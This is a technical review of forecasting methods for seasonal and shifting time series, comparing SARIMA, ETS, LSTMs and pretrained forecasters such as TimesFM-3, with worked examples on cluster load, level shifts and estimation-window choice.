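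A sudden change in level can also produce a high autocorrelation at the seasonal lag. Suppose a cluster's load has no daily pattern, only random noise, and halfway through the 15 days it drops by ten times the standard deviation of that noise. Almost every reading before the drop is then above the overall mean, and almost every later one is below it. The autocorrelation at lag 72 is about 0.77, even though the series has no season. The rest of the autocorrelation curve helps distinguish this case from a real daily cycle. After such a drop, the values at lags 71 and 73 are nearly the same as at 72, whereas a daily cycle produces a peak at 72 and usually a trough near 36.

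Automatic tests can make the same mistake. The benchmark methods of the M4 competition treat a series as seasonal if

$$|r_m| > 1.645\sqrt{\frac{1 + 2\sum_{i=1}^{m-1} r_i^2}{T}}$$

For the cluster with the drop, the right-hand side is about 0.52, so the test falsely indicates a daily season. Subtracting each half's mean before the test removes the false signal.

Seasonal strength compares the size of the pattern with the noise around it. A procedure called STL first splits the series into a trend $T_t$, a seasonal part $S_t$ and a remainder $R_t$. Let $D_t = S_t + R_t$ be the series without its trend. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) then measures how much smaller the variance of the remainder is, as a fraction of the variance of $D_t$:

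$$F_S = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\operatorname{Var}(D_t) - \operatorname{Var}(R_t)}{\operatorname{Var}(D_t)}\right)$$

If the seasonal part and the remainder are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 3, $D_t$ has a variance of 12 and the strength is $(12 - 3)/12 = 0.75$. A value near 0 means almost no seasonality. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) counts values above 0.75 as high and values below 0.25 as low.

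These limits are unreliable for short series. If the seasonal part is the average of each position in the cycle, pure noise observed over $k$ cycles has an expected seasonal strength of about $1/k$, because the averages fit some of the noise. This is 0.07 for 15 daily cycles but 0.5 for two weekly cycles, so a weekly strength of 0.5 on one of the clusters would not be evidence of a weekly pattern.

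The analyst also has to supply the season length, and each seasonal strength value measures only one season. *It's TIME* (2026), which describes a forecasting benchmark, calculates the strength of only the dominant season to keep datasets comparable. For the clusters, it would be better to follow *GRATIS* (2019), which describes a method for generating artificial series and calculates a separate strength for each season. A cluster such as MD could then have one value for its daily cycle and another for its weekly cycle.

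### Counting complete cycles

Fifteen days contain 15 daily cycles but only two complete weekly ones. Nashold and Krishnan used 12 days for fitting, which contain only one full week. A model can hardly learn a weekly pattern from that, because it cannot distinguish a normal Saturday from an unusual one. The M4 test requires at least three cycles and treats shorter series as non-seasonal.

A simpler description of the season can help when the series covers few cycles. A weekly pattern at 20-minute resolution has 504 positions, each with its own typical load. An analyst who expects quiet weekends could instead use a daily pattern and add one coefficient for weekends. That coefficient would still be uncertain, because 15 days contain only four or five weekend days.

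A series can contain many cycles that do not resemble each other, so counting them is not enough. If a machine changes its schedule in the second week, its 15 daily cycles follow two different patterns, each with a shorter history. Comparing the average day in the first half of the series with the average day in the second half would reveal the change.

### Stationarity tests and level shifts

The next decision is whether to difference the series. Analysts often use the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, which fits the equation

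$$x_t - x_{t-1} = a + \gamma x_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{p}\delta_i\,(x_{t-i} - x_{t-i-1}) + w_t$$

If $\gamma$ is zero, the series has a unit root, which means every shock has a permanent effect and the series has no fixed mean to return to. If $\gamma$ is negative, the series tends to return to its mean. The test assumes a unit root and rejects that assumption when the estimate of $\gamma$ is enough standard errors below zero.

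Gupta and Lane's test on the deep-water temperatures gave a statistic of −5.41, which clearly rejected non-stationarity, but the series still had a yearly cycle. The test does not detect seasonal patterns, so a series can pass it and still need seasonal terms. Most of the clusters also passed a stationarity test, and they too may still need seasonal terms.

Gupta and Lane concluded that their series needed a seasonal difference but no ordinary one. Their automatic search then chose a SARIMA$(3,1,2)(2,0,1)_{12}$, which has an ordinary difference and no seasonal one. They preferred it to a hand-built model with a seasonal difference because its Akaike information criterion was lower (−1260.55 against −1195.02). This is a weak reason, because the criterion cannot fairly compare models that difference the data differently.

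Gupta and Lane also found that an LSTM beat SARIMA one month ahead on every series they report, with a root mean squared error of 0.09 °C at this station. But they filled missing months with straight lines between measurements. Each filled value depends on the next real measurement, so a model that can extend the line has partial information about the value it is forecasting.

A level shift can make a stationary series look as if it had a unit root. In the example of the cluster that drops halfway, the noise values are independent, yet the autocorrelation at lag 1 is about 0.96. A regression of each value on the previous one therefore gives a weight close to 1, as it would for a series with a unit root. *Analysis of Price and Income Elasticities of Energy Demand in Ecuador* (2016), which applies the economist Pierre Perron's approach to this problem, notes that breaks push the usual tests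 towards accepting non-stationarity. Perron's approach adds to the test equation a variable that is 0 before the break and 1 after it, so that the test measures persistence around two levels instead of one.

The analyst often does not know the date of the break. *Can Renewable Energy Mitigate Inflationary Pressures from Energy Imports?* (2026) describes two tests that estimate it from the data. The Zivot–Andrews test allows for one break in level, trend or both. The Lee–Strazicich test allows for one or two breaks. It permits them whether or not the series has a unit root, which reduces false rejections.

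Unit root tests that tolerate breaks need long series. *Unit Root Testing with Slowly Varying Trends* (2020) simulated a series that was stationary apart from a sharp break, with an autoregressive weight of 0.9. Across three settings, one version of its test correctly rejected the unit root in 9% to 16% of simulations with 100 values and in 65% to 84% with 300. With 100 values, a failure to reject is therefore almost no evidence of a unit root.

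Stationarity tests can also miss small shifts. *From nonstationarity to stationarity via 1/f noise* (2026) put a shift in the middle of simulated series. Neither of two tests reliably detected a shift of 1 unit, which was small compared with the noise. With shifts of 1.5 and 2 units, one test classified the series as non-stationary, but the other still missed the change in several cases. A series classified as stationary may therefore still contain a shift large enough to affect spending on machines.

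An analyst can also test for the break directly. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, warn that some tests become worse at detecting a shift as it grows. One reason is that a test may estimate the noise as if there were no shift, so a large shift inflates the estimate and becomes harder to detect. They recommend Wald-type tests, which estimate the noise after allowing for the break. Tests for a single break work especially poorly when a series changes level and later returns, as happens when a cluster goes idle and restarts. When the number of breaks is unknown, Casini and Perron prefer a test that considers several possible numbers at once.

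### Switching, bursts and many zeros

A cluster that switches between busy and idle can pass all the earlier checks, because its mean may be constant over the long run and its autocorrelation may be high at many lags. A histogram will show one hump near 0 and another near 100, with little in between. Since a single lasting drop also produces two humps, the analyst should also count the switches and list how long each busy and idle spell lasts. A seasonal model may work if busy spells begin at the same hour every day, but if the times are irregular, it will probably forecast a seasonal pattern that doesn't exist, as SARIMA did on SD.

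Checks on a series with many zeros should include the number of zeros, the average gap between non-zero values and how much those values vary. Forecasters of spare-parts demand call such series intermittent. Processor load in a cluster rarely reaches exactly zero, so counting values below a small threshold, such as 1%, would be more useful. The count doesn't show when the zeros occur, and zeros that follow a timetable can be easy to forecast.

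### A simulation with nine known processes

With real data, nobody can be sure which model is correct. In a study from October 2026, Ebrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by generating series from nine processes. Four are ARIMA models, including one seasonal model, SARIMA$(1,0,0)(1,1,0)_{12}$. The fifth is an exponential smoothing model with trend and seasonality, and the sixth is an autoregressive model whose errors vary more in some periods than in others. The last three have a level shift, S-shaped growth or intermittent demand, and neither classical family describes them correctly.

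The researchers generated 200 series of each process at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 values), for a total of 7,200 series. Every method forecast the next 12 steps. The classical methods were the seasonal naive forecast, automatic versions of ARIMA and ETS, the Theta method (described below), and an average of the Theta, ETS and ARIMA forecasts. The researchers compared these with TimesFM-3, a pretrained network with 330 million weights that Google released in August 2026. They gave the classical methods the true season length but gave the network only the raw values. They specified the main comparison in writing before producing any forecasts. TimesFM-3's training data cannot have included these series, but it may have included similar artificial ones.

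These are the mean MASE values for the seasonal ARIMA process, where lower is better:

| Months of history | Seasonal naive | Automatic ARIMA | Automatic ETS | Theta | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.029 | 2.284 | 3.602 | 4.146 | 1.321 |
| 48 | 1.021 | 1.014 | 1.720 | 1.944 | 1.295 |
| 96 | 1.005 | 0.886 | 2.407 | 2.910 | 1.124 |
| 200 | 1.053 | 0.886 | 1.085 | 4.155 | 1.161 |

With four or more yearly cycles, automatic ARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. The seasonal naive forecast also beat the network at every length. On the seasonal smoothing process, automatic ARIMA's lead over the network was smaller, at 4% to 12%. The high value for automatic ETS at 96 months comes from a software fault, and another implementation scored 1.04 on the same series.

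When the researchers gave TimesFM-3 the month of the year as an additional input, its error rose in seven of eight seasonal cases, so the missing season length alone does not explain why it did worse than automatic ARIMA. ARIMA's lead remained when the researchers drew each series' coefficients separately from a wide range, so it did not depend on the coefficients they had first chosen. Outliers narrowed the lead, and with them ARIMA was ahead at only two of the three longer lengths, by 15% and 5%.

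### When the correct model cannot be estimated

With only two seasonal cycles of data, automatic ARIMA did much worse than the network, scoring 2.284 against 1.321, even though the data came from an ARIMA process. It selected a non-seasonal model for all 200 series. Automatic ETS did the same on data from an ETS process and scored 3.03, while the seasonal naive forecast scored 1.14.

Even when the correct equation is known, a series can be too short to estimate its coefficients. The seasonal ARIMA process uses differences from the same month a year earlier, so 24 months of data give 12 differences. Its seasonal coefficient describes how each difference depends on the one 12 months before it. No two of the 12 differences are that far apart, so the data contain no direct evidence about the coefficient. With 48 months of data, there are 36 differences and 24 pairs that are 12 months apart.

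For ETS, the obstacle is the number of parameters. The method chooses between forms with the corrected Akaike criterion

$$\text{AICc} = -2\ln L + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{T-k-1}$$

where $L$ measures how well the model fits and $k$ is the number of parameters. A seasonal form without a trend has 15 of them: two smoothing fractions, a starting level, 11 free starting values for the months and the variance of the errors. The simplest non-seasonal form has three. With 24 months of data, the seasonal form's penalty is larger by about 83. To make up for it, this form would have to reduce the sum of squared errors by a factor of about 31. With 48 months, a factor of 2.2 is enough. This fits the forms that the software chose, which were seasonal for none of the 200 smoothing series at 24 months and for all of them at 48.

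It is therefore reasonable for the automatic methods to be conservative about fitting so many parameters, but here that led to poor forecasts. The seasonal naive forecast avoids this trade-off because the only setting it needs is the monthly frequency of the data. It had the lowest error of all methods on both seasonal processes at 24 months.

Ebrahim and colleagues also tested an ARIMA model using the true orders, so that only the coefficients had to be estimated. It beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 combinations of ARIMA process and length. With 24 values, choosing the orders automatically raised the error on the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes by 10% to 14%. Much of automatic ARIMA's weakness on short series therefore comes from having to choose a model. On the seasonal process, 24 months cover only two yearly cycles, and 156 of the 200 fits failed to converge even with the true orders.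 The researchers do not interpret that result.

The advantage of the seasonal naive forecast depends on knowing the season length. In another version of the experiment, with varying coefficients, the classical methods relied on the M4 test for seasonality. The test cannot run on only two cycles, so every 24-month series was treated as non-seasonal. The naive forecast's error on the seasonal ARIMA process then rose from 1.09 to 4.26, while TimesFM-3's error stayed at 1.45. For monthly sales, someone who knows the business can supply the season length of 12 without a test. For a cluster with unfamiliar users, a pretrained network may be the safer choice until more data arrive.

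At 12 steps ahead, TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method for each process and length, across all nine processes. Automatic ARIMA's worst ratio was 2.22, on the seasonal process with two cycles, and it fell to 1.62 without the two-cycle cases. TimesFM-3's worst-case advantage did not last over longer horizons.

### Seasonal patterns that drift

Theta's error on the seasonal ARIMA process more than doubled when the history grew from 48 to 200 months. Theta first removes a seasonal pattern, then combines a trend line with exponential smoothing, and then puts the pattern back. It estimates one fixed pattern from the entire history, but in this process the pattern drifts, because each month starts from its value a year earlier and changes from there. A strong July can gradually become a weak one.

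A simplified case shows why more history makes this worse. Suppose the July value takes an independent random step each year. The average of the last four Julys is typically about 0.9 steps from the current value, and the average of the last 16 is about 2.2 steps from it. The seasonal naive forecast avoids this error because it uses only the latest July. Seasonal ARIMA also starts from recent values, and it can estimate how much of last year's change carries over.

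Seasonal strength can be high even when the seasonal pattern drifts, because STL can let the seasonal component change over time. A plot with a separate line for each month across the years shows the drift better, if there are enough years.

### Intermittent demand and the choice of error measure

The intermittent process has no season. In each period, demand occurs with a probability of 0.3, and its size is 1 plus a random count that averages 4. TimesFM-3's MASE was 22% to 26% lower than that of the best general-purpose classical method, but its squared errors were larger than those of the best such method at every length.

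Absolute error favours forecasts of the median, and squared error favours forecasts of the mean, in both training and scoring. Here the median demand is zero and the mean is 1.5 units per period. TimesFM-3 outputs a median, which suits MASE because MASE is based on absolute error.

Forecasting zero in every period gave a lower MASE than the network, 0.668 to 0.718 across the four lengths compared with 0.683 to 0.780, even though a shop that followed this forecast would never order any stock. When the researchers averaged the network's nine quantile forecasts instead of using its median, its squared-error score was about the same as that of the historical mean. The quantile forecasts themselves did slightly worse than the quantiles of past demand. The network's apparent advantage therefore disappeared when it was compared with simple summaries of past demand.

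The simulated demand was independent from one period to the next, which is the best case for summaries such as the overall mean. When bursts come in groups, recent values contain information that the overall mean ignores, so a network or another model could do better. A cluster that stays busy for hours after it switches on is closer to the second case.

### One LSTM on five weekly series

A study of real demand data suggests that LSTMs do well on regular series and poorly on noisy ones. Baráth, Veres and Bányai (2026), in *Beyond Traditional Forecasting Methods*, tested the same LSTM design on five materials used by a manufacturer. The network had one layer of 32 units, and it received the last 12 weeks of demand and their moving average. The study compared it with ARIMA, Holt's method (exponential smoothing with a trend) and simpler forecasts, using 100 weeks for fitting and 10 for testing.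 The error measure was the sum of the absolute errors over the ten weeks, after scaling each item by its peak:

| Item | Pattern | ARIMA | Holt | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Regular, little noise | 3.04 | 2.83 | 0.31 |
| B | Regular, with zeros and peaks | 2.54 | 3.47 | 0.12 |
| C | Irregular spikes | 2.72 | 2.00 | 2.89 |
| D | Occasional repetition | 2.23 | 2.02 | 2.23 |
| E | Strong irregular swings | 1.84 | 0.98 | 1.83 |

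The LSTM forecast items A and B far more accurately than the competing models, none of which had a seasonal term. The published figures suggest that demand for both items repeated every ten weeks. Item A's ten test values, repeated ten times, would give a mean of 23.10 and a standard deviation of 16.43, exactly what the study reports for the series. Item B's test values also reproduce its reported mean and standard deviation. If demand did repeat this way, a seasonal naive forecast with a ten-week season would have been almost perfect. The LSTM's 12-week window covered a full cycle, while the ARIMA models used lags of at most three weeks. The reverse was true on the clusters, where SARIMA could use the daily cycle and the LSTM was limited to the previous two hours.

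Some simple checks can also mislead, as with items A and B, which varied the most relative to their means but were the easiest to forecast. Item B's zeros were part of the pattern. Checking only for a yearly season would have missed the ten-week cycle, but computing the autocorrelation at all lags up to perhaps a third of the series' length would probably have revealed it.

Holt's better results on the other three items deserve little weight. Baráth and colleagues set the smoothing fractions with a spreadsheet tool that minimised the error against "the observed values", which seem to have included the test weeks. The simple exponential smoothing forecast is constant over the ten weeks, and for all five items it lies between the fifth and sixth largest test values, where a constant forecast has the lowest possible absolute error. Holt's straight-line forecasts also pass exactly through individual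 test values.

The remaining models, ARIMA and the LSTM, were close on item C and almost identical on D and E. With no stable pattern to learn, both mostly forecast values near the long-run mean.

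## Choosing how much history the model sees

The length of the LSTM's input probably partly explains both its success on the manufacturer's ten-week cycle and its poor three-day forecasts on the clusters. Forecasters can easily confuse this length with three others, and changing the wrong one will not fix the problem.

### Four different lengths

Besides the input window, a forecaster has to set or know the total history (all the data on record), the estimation window (the part used to fit the model) and the batch size (the number of training examples used in each weight update).

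| Length | In the cluster study | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| Total history | 1,080 readings (15 days) | More data to choose from |
| Estimation window | 864 readings (12 days) | Steadier coefficients, but older data |
| Input window | 6 readings (2 hours) | More readings behind each forecast |
| Batch size | 100 examples | Fewer weight updates per pass through the data |

Both models were fitted on the same 12 days of data, but SARIMA's longest autoregressive lag was 217 steps, or just over three days, while the LSTM's input covered six days. *GatedLinear* (Tan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists an input length of 336 and a batch size of 128 as separate settings.

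The distinction between estimation window and input window partly disappears for a pretrained forecaster. Its weights come from other series, so the series being forecast can affect the forecast only through the input window.

### What the input window has to contain

A single reading shows the level of the load but not whether it is rising or falling, so most networks receive several. For example, *Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for long-term time series forecasting* (Frion, Drumetz and colleagues, 2025) extends a network that forecasts from one observation to accept several consecutive ones. A few readings are enough to show a direction, but showing a seasonal pattern takes many more.

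If a network forecasts the next 20-minute reading, its input window must hold the last 72 readings to include the value from the same time yesterday, and the last 504 to include the value from the same time last week. A window of six readings covers only the last two hours. If the load has been steady at 40% for that long, the input is the same at eight in the morning as at eight in the evening, so the network makes the same forecast, even if the load always climbs in the morning and falls in the evening.

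Longer windows leave fewer training examples. For forecasts of three steps, 12 days of data yield 856 examples with a window of 6 readings, 790 with a window of 72 and 358 with a window of 504. With the longest window, a linear model with one weight per reading would have to fit 504 weights for each forecast step from 358 examples, and many different sets of weights would match the training data perfectly.

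An LSTM avoids this problem because it uses the same weights at every step, so a longer window adds no weights. But it has to preserve information through many updates. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, only 0.05% of the old cell state remains after 72 steps. At 0.99, 48% remains after 72 steps but only 0.6% after 504. Training therefore has to find weights that keep the gate very close to 1 for the useful part of the state, and lengthening the window does not ensure that it will.

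An analyst can give a network the daily cycle with fewer inputs by adding the time of day, usually as the two numbers $\sin(2\pi k/72)$ and $\cos(2\pi k/72)$ for position $k$ in the day, which gives 23:40 and midnight similar values. The network can then learn the typical load at each time of day from the whole estimation window. Its inputs still don't include yesterday's load, so if the machines start a new schedule, it keeps forecasting the old one until someone retrains it.

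Another option is to give the model only selected older readings. The last six readings plus the values from the same time yesterday and last week make eight inputs instead of 504. The model then adjusts to a new schedule within a day, but if yesterday's reading was faulty, the error directly affects today's forecast.

The network can also carry its hidden state from one window to the next instead of starting from zero. The state can then hold information from yesterday even though the window covers only two hours. However, training usually calculates weight changes within each window separately, so it does not directly teach the network to keep information for later windows.

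### Accuracy with longer input windows

In *A Comparative Study of LSTM Efficiency vs. Transformer Power for Localized Time*, Sarkar and Chu tested several LSTM-based networks with input windows of up to 12 steps and found that the length had little effect on accuracy. With 20-minute readings, 12 steps would cover only four hours, and a test limited to that range cannot show whether a full day of history would help.

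Much of the research on longer windows concerns transformers, networks that weight each part of the input by comparing it with the others. In 2022 Zeng, Chen, Zhang and Xu questioned the value of this approach in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* Their alternative, DLinear, splits the input window into a trend and a seasonal part and calculates each forecast value as a weighted sum of the two parts' values.

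In tests by Tan and colleagues in 2026, DLinear's simple weighted sum could use a long window about as well as a much more complicated network on most of eight standard datasets. With a window of 336 steps, and averaging over forecasts of 48 to 336 steps, DLinear's mean squared error was 0.267, the same as that of the transformer PatchTST and lower than the 0.294 of another transformer, iTransformer. On road traffic, though, iTransformer had the lowest error of all ten models, 0.367 against DLinear's 0.416. Tan and colleagues attribute this to iTransformer's ability to model relations between the 862 road sensors, which DLinear treats separately.

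Tan and colleagues then varied the window length for their own model, GatedLinear, while keeping the horizon at 96 steps. GatedLinear blends three simple forecasts: one from the trend and seasonal parts, one from recent changes, and one that repeats an average of recent cycles. Longer windows improved its forecasts on the Traffic and Weather datasets, which have stable daily or weekly patterns. Very long windows made its forecasts worse on Exchange, a dataset of daily currency rates, and on ETTm1, a dataset of 15-minute readings from electricity transformers. On three other datasets, a medium-length window gave the best or nearly the best forecasts.

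The authors suggest that old readings help when they repeat a stable cycle and mislead when the series has since changed. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause, because a longer window also adds weights to the model and leaves fewer training examples. The same number of steps also covers different lengths of time in different datasets. A window of 336 steps is two weeks of hourly traffic, three and a half days of transformer readings and more than a year of exchange rates. Cycles are therefore a more useful measure of the window than steps.

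A second experiment by Tan and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of old data. They varied only the number of past cycles in GatedLinear's average, using hourly transformer readings. Three to five daily cycles worked best and ten did worse. Averaging more days removes more noise, but it also includes days when the level or the size of the daily swing was different.

For LSTMs, the best evidence comes from the Texas electricity grid. In *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, Za'ter and Hodge (2026) trained several networks on five-minute data and forecast the next 24 hours using three window lengths. They reported mean absolute error as a percentage of the peak value. For solar power, the LSTM's error was 7.10% with the shortest window and 6.71% with a 24-hour window, a reduction of 5%. The same change in window reduced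 the error of TimesFM by 13%, from 4.28% to 3.71%. This was an earlier version of Google's pretrained forecaster, which they had trained further on the Texas data. For electricity demand, the LSTM's error barely changed, from 3.82% to 3.76%.

The paper's text gives the shortest window as six hours, but its table gives 60 minutes, so it is unclear how much longer the windows became. In either case, the LSTM made little use of the extra readings. Za'ter and Hodge suspect that its architecture is the limit, and a day of five-minute data does require it to carry information through 288 steps.

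Window length also explains little of the gap between the two networks, because TimesFM with its shortest window was far more accurate than the LSTM with its longest. Longer windows did not always help, since two of the five pretrained networks had a higher root mean squared error on solar power with a 24-hour window than with the middle length.

### Real series with a shortened history

Statistical models also need enough history, but for them it mainly serves to estimate coefficients. Ebrahim and colleagues tested how much they need by shortening 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition. Each method forecast the same 18 months from the last 24, 48 or 96 observations or from the full history, which had a median length of 281. To keep the scores comparable, the researchers always divided the errors by the naive error on the full history. The table includes TiRex, a smaller pretrained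 forecaster, and the average of the Theta, ETS and ARIMA forecasts:

| Method | Last 24 | Last 48 | Last 96 | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Theta | 1.150 | 1.011 | 1.003 | 1.006 |
| Automatic ETS | 1.129 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.966 |
| Average of the three | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
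| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

Extending the history from two years to four reduced automatic ARIMA's error by 13% and TimesFM-3's by 8%. Extending it from eight years to the full history reduced their errors by only 4% and 1%, and did not improve Theta at all. With 24 observations, the two networks had lower error than every statistical method, although the researchers did not test whether the difference was significant. With 48, the average of the three statistical forecasts matched the networks.

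This matches the simulations, in which two yearly cycles were too few for the automatic methods to fit a seasonal model. A shorter history makes ARIMA's coefficients less certain because they are estimated from it, while TimesFM-3 loses only part of its input and keeps the same weights. Some of these series may also have been in TimesFM-3's training data, which would make it less dependent on the input.

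The best amount of history differs between series. If a series changed level six years ago, the last 48 observations may produce a better forecast than the full history, but a series with no such change may benefit from every additional year. An average over 1,000 series shows that more history usually does little harm, but we can't tell from it whether a particular series has a break that makes its older data misleading.

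### The estimation window after a level shift

In May 2023, the chair of a parliamentary committee asked the Bank of England's chief economist, Huw Pill, why the Bank used only the last 30 years to assess inflation risks when it had existed for more than 300 (Pesaran and Smith, 2024, *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns*). Pill replied that monetary policy had worked differently before then. But the 30 years up to 2019 contained no shocks comparable to the pandemic or the effects of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In February 2022 the Bank forecast inflation of 5.5% for the first quarter of 2023, and inflation turned out to be 10.2%. Other central banks made similar errors, so the choice of a 30-year window cannot be the whole explanation.

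For a simple level shift, the trade-off can be calculated exactly. Suppose a series varies around a constant mean with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and then its mean shifts by $\delta$. The forecaster has $n$ readings from after the shift and wants to estimate the new mean. Adding $m$ readings from before the shift makes the average less noisy, but it also pulls the average towards the old level by $m\delta/(n+m)$. The expected squared error of the estimate is the square of this bias plus the variance of the average:

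$$E(m) = \left(\frac{m\,\delta}{n+m}\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n+m}$$

The table shows this error for five readings after the shift, with the noise variance set to 1:

| Old readings included | Shift of 0.5 standard deviations | Shift of 10 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.174 | 2.94 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 14.19 |
| 10 | 0.178 | 44.51 |
| 20 | 0.200 | 64.04 |

With the small shift, including three old readings gives the best estimate, and the benefit has disappeared by the twentieth. With the large shift, including just one makes the error almost 15 times as large. For example, if a cluster's load drops by 50 points and its noise has a standard deviation of 5 points, one old reading among six raises the estimated level by 8.3 points.

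Setting $E(m) < E(0)$ and simplifying shows when old readings help at all:

$$\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2} < \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}$$

Multiplying the right-hand side by $\sigma^2$ gives the variance of the difference between the averages of the new and old readings. Old readings therefore help only if the shift is smaller than one standard error of that difference. A conventional significance test requires a difference of about two standard errors, so a shift can be large enough to make old data harmful but too small for the test to detect reliably.

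The best number of old readings to include is $m^* = n/(2n\delta^2/\sigma^2 - 1)$, which is 3.3 in the example with the small shift. If the denominator is zero or negative, every additional old reading helps. The gain from old readings shrinks as new data arrive. With 20 readings after the small shift instead of five, the best choice is two old ones, and including them reduces the error of the estimated mean by only 5%.

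The 20% gain with five readings improves the forecast only slightly, because the next reading has its own noise, with a variance of 1. The squared error of the forecast falls from 1.20 to 1.16. After the large shift, including one old reading raises that error from 1.20 to 3.94. If a large shift seems likely, discarding too much old data is therefore safer than discarding too little, at least when estimating a level.

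Real series complicate the calculation. If consecutive readings depend on each other with an autoregressive weight of 0.6, about four of them contain as much information about the mean as one independent reading. Matching five independent readings would then take about 20 actual ones, or almost seven hours of cluster data. A seasonal model must also estimate the daily pattern as well as the level, and a few hours of data after a drop are not enough for that. A forecaster who discards everything older therefore loses the daily pattern, even if it has not changed.

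### Choosing the window from the data

In practice, the size of the shift is unknown, and often its date is too. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) traces two common solutions back to a 2007 paper by Pesaran and Timmermann, which showed that data from before a break can still be useful. One is cross-validation, which fits the model on windows of different lengths, forecasts recent readings left out of the fits, and keeps the length with the lowest error. This works poorly just after a shift, when there are hardly any new readings to test on. It can also be slow. At 45 minutes per fit, trying ten windows for the cluster study's SARIMA model would take up to seven and a half hours per cluster.

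The other solution is to combine forecasts from several windows. In the example with the small shift, suppose the forecaster averages two estimates, one from the five new readings alone and one from those five plus 15 old ones. The expected squared error is 0.123, compared with 0.160 for the best single window. Averaging does better because it gives old readings some weight, but less than new ones, while a single window weights all its readings equally. Exponential smoothing also gives older readings less weight.

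But the same average would be very inaccurate after the large shift, with an error of about 14. The ideal total weight for the 15 old readings is 39% after the small shift and 0.2% after the large one. Combining windows is therefore a good precaution against small changes, but forecasters still need to detect large ones.

Li and colleagues propose a method for finding the longest window that still agrees with recent data. The method rejects a window if its estimate fits the readings in any shorter window much worse than the shorter window's own estimate does. To define "much worse", it draws random samples with replacement from the shorter window, recalculates the estimate for each sample, and measures how much worse each new estimate fits the original readings than the original estimate does. The threshold is the value that 90% of these differences stay below. For readings that depend on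 each other, the method draws blocks of consecutive readings instead of single ones.

When the model estimates a mean, the method compares two averages. With five recent readings and normally distributed noise, it would accept a gap of up to roughly 0.74 standard deviations. After the large shift, including one old reading creates an average gap of 1.67, so the method would usually reject it. After the small shift, the average gap never exceeds 0.5, however many old readings the window includes. The method would therefore usually accept a very long window, even though including more than 20 old readings gives a higher error than including none. It chooses the longest window with no visible sign of a shift, which may not be the window with the lowest error.

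Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated series of 2,000 values. The task was to estimate the 95th percentile, a common measure of financial risk, which is harder to estimate than a mean. In one setting the mean shifted once, by two standard deviations of the noise. In another it shifted twice, by two and then by four. They also tested an earlier adaptive method that uses a preset formula for the threshold. These are the mean squared errors:

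| Window | One shift | Two shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, threshold from resampling | 0.019 | 0.059 |
| Adaptive, preset threshold | 0.072 | 0.373 |
| Last 250 values | 0.028 | 0.156 |
| Last 500 values | 0.050 | 0.303 |
| Last 750 values | 0.071 | 0.393 |
| Full history | 0.125 | 0.503 |

The new method had the lowest error in both settings, but the older one did worse than using the last 250 values. Choosing the window from the data therefore does not always help, and the results depend heavily on the threshold.

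The comparison also somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the shortest fixed window had 250 values. The error due to a shift is roughly proportional to the window length, since it lasts until the old values have left the window, while the error due to noise is inversely proportional to it. This rule and the published figures for one shift give an error of about 0.021 for a fixed window of 100 values, almost as low as the adaptive method's 0.019. The adaptive method's main advantage is that the user doesn't have to know a good window length in advance.

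Some series drift gradually instead of jumping. In *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities*, Djogbenou (2026) develops a method for choosing the window in this case, when a regression forecasts one series from a few common factors behind many others. The method first fits the regression to a long pilot window, letting the coefficients change linearly over time, to estimate their values at the end of the data. It then selects the shorter window whose ordinary forecast is closest to the forecast from those estimates.

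The theory also implies that the best window grows more slowly than the amount of data. In a window of $R$ readings out of $T$, the error in the coefficients due to noise is proportional to $1/\sqrt{R}$, while the error due to drift is proportional to $R/T$. If one ignores the extra error from estimating the factors, the best window is proportional to $T^{2/3}$. Measuring eight times as often over the same period would therefore require a window with four times as many readings, which covers half as much time.

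This method assumes gradual change, so it is a poor choice for a cluster that has just fallen idle. In the simplest case, the only coefficient is the level. If the load drops nine tenths of the way through the pilot window, a straight line fitted to the whole window ends above the new level by 63% of the drop.

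## Forecasting many steps ahead

Three days of 20-minute readings are 216 steps. An LSTM that outputs three values must run 72 times to cover them, and from the third run on, a two-hour input window contains only the network's own forecasts. A SARIMA model with a daily season links each value to the value at the same time the day before, so the end of the third day is only three seasonal steps from the observed data. This probably explains much of SARIMA's lead in the three-day cluster forecasts.

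### How a SARIMA forecast develops

The terms for recent values lose their influence quickly. With a weight of 0.6 on the previous reading, only 0.2% of today's deviation from the mean remains after 12 steps, or four hours. Later forecasts therefore come almost entirely from the seasonal terms. In a model with a single seasonal autoregressive term and no differencing, the forecast $k$ seasons ahead is

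$$\hat{z}_{T+km} = \Phi^k z_T$$

where $z$ is the distance from the mean. If $\Phi$ is 0.9, the forecast keeps 90% of the latest daily pattern on the first day, 81% on the second and 73% on the third. After 30 days it keeps 4% and is nearly flat. A coefficient of 0.5 leaves only 12.5% on the third day.

With seasonal differencing, the seasonal pattern does not fade as the forecast extends. The simplest such model, the seasonal naive forecast, repeats the last day indefinitely. If an outage emptied a cluster between two and four this morning, the model forecasts an empty cluster at that time every morning. A seasonal moving average term reduces this effect by averaging over earlier days. With a coefficient of −0.7, for example, the latest day has a weight of 30%. The averaged pattern still repeats for as long as the forecast runs, even if a customer has cancelled the nightly job that caused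 it.

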